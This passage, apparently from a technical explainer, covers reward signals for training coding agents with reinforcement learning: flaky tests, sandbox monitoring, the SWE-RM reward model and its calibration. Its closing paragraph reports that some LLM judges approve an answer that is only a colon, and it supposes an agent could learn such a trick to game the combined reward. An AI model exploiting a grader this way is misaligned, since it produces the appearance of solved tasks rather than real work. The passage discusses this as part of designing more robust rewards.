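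Periodically rerunning the reference patch can reveal expired dates and changed services as well as an overloaded cluster. The trainer can also regrade a few of the model's patches that passed earlier. If they now fail while the reference patch still passes, the environment may have lost something that only the model's patches need.

Du and colleagues check the configuration and available resources before each run. During training, they display why rollouts ended and let researchers inspect individual rollouts. *Code-A1* checks its sandbox service every 30 seconds and restarts it after a fault. Better monitoring can help a lot when the infrastructure is the main problem. Training collapsed about a tenth as often after the sandbox repairs that the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes.

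### A second opinion from a reward model

A trainer can also use a signal that does not come from running tests. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a language model to read an agent's entire attempt and predict whether it solved the issue. The model answers YES or NO, and the probability of YES becomes a score between 0 and 1. Their combined reward adds this score to the test result:

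| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1 + score |
| Agent does not finish | −0.5 + score |
| Any other failure | score |

In the earlier group, three correct patches pass, one correct patch fails because of a flake, and four patches are wrong. If we add a score of 0.9 to the reward of each correct patch and 0.2 to that of each wrong one, the correct patch that fails gets an advantage of −0.03 instead of −0.77. But if all eight patches are correct and have equal scores, the one that fails still gets −2.65, because every reward rises by the same amount.

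Shum and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with tests and scores combined reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with scores alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. The table shows success rates on four other benchmarks.

| Feedback | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
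|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Score from a poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The gain from combining the score with the test reward does not show that the score corrected flaky failures. The test reward used only fail-to-pass tests, so flaky pass-to-pass tests could not affect it. Shum and colleagues attribute the weaker result from tests alone to noisy, incomplete tests and to the lack of detail in a reward of 0 or 1.

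The last row shows how much a bad reward model can harm training. Shum and colleagues found that two models could be equally good at choosing the best of several attempts but differ greatly in how well they work as rewards. They recommend also measuring AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, and calibration error, the typical gap between the score and the actual success rate. In an early comparison, using the two models to choose attempts improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUC differed by 0.095, and training with the worse one collapsed.

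The finished SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on which agent wrote the attempts. A pass-or-fail grader has an AUC of $(1+J)/2$, so the flaky suite in the running example would score 0.975. The comparison is rough because the SWE-RM figure mixes attempts at different tasks, but a reward model of this quality is no replacement for a mostly stable test suite. SWE-RM also learned from attempts labelled by tests, so it may have learned some of the tests' errors.

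The reward model could still help decide which failures to retry. If a patch fails the tests but the reward model scores it highly, the grader could rerun the tests and use the new result. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar arrangement in mathematics, where a small model reviews only the answers that a rule-based grader has rejected. This improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The judge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reviews only passes, so it can catch wrong patches that pass but not correct patches that fail because of a flaky test.

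Using the score only to trigger a retry also makes it harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models used as judges will approve an answer that is just a single colon. An agent that learned a similar trick could earn a high score directly under the combined reward, but with retries it would gain only another run of the tests.
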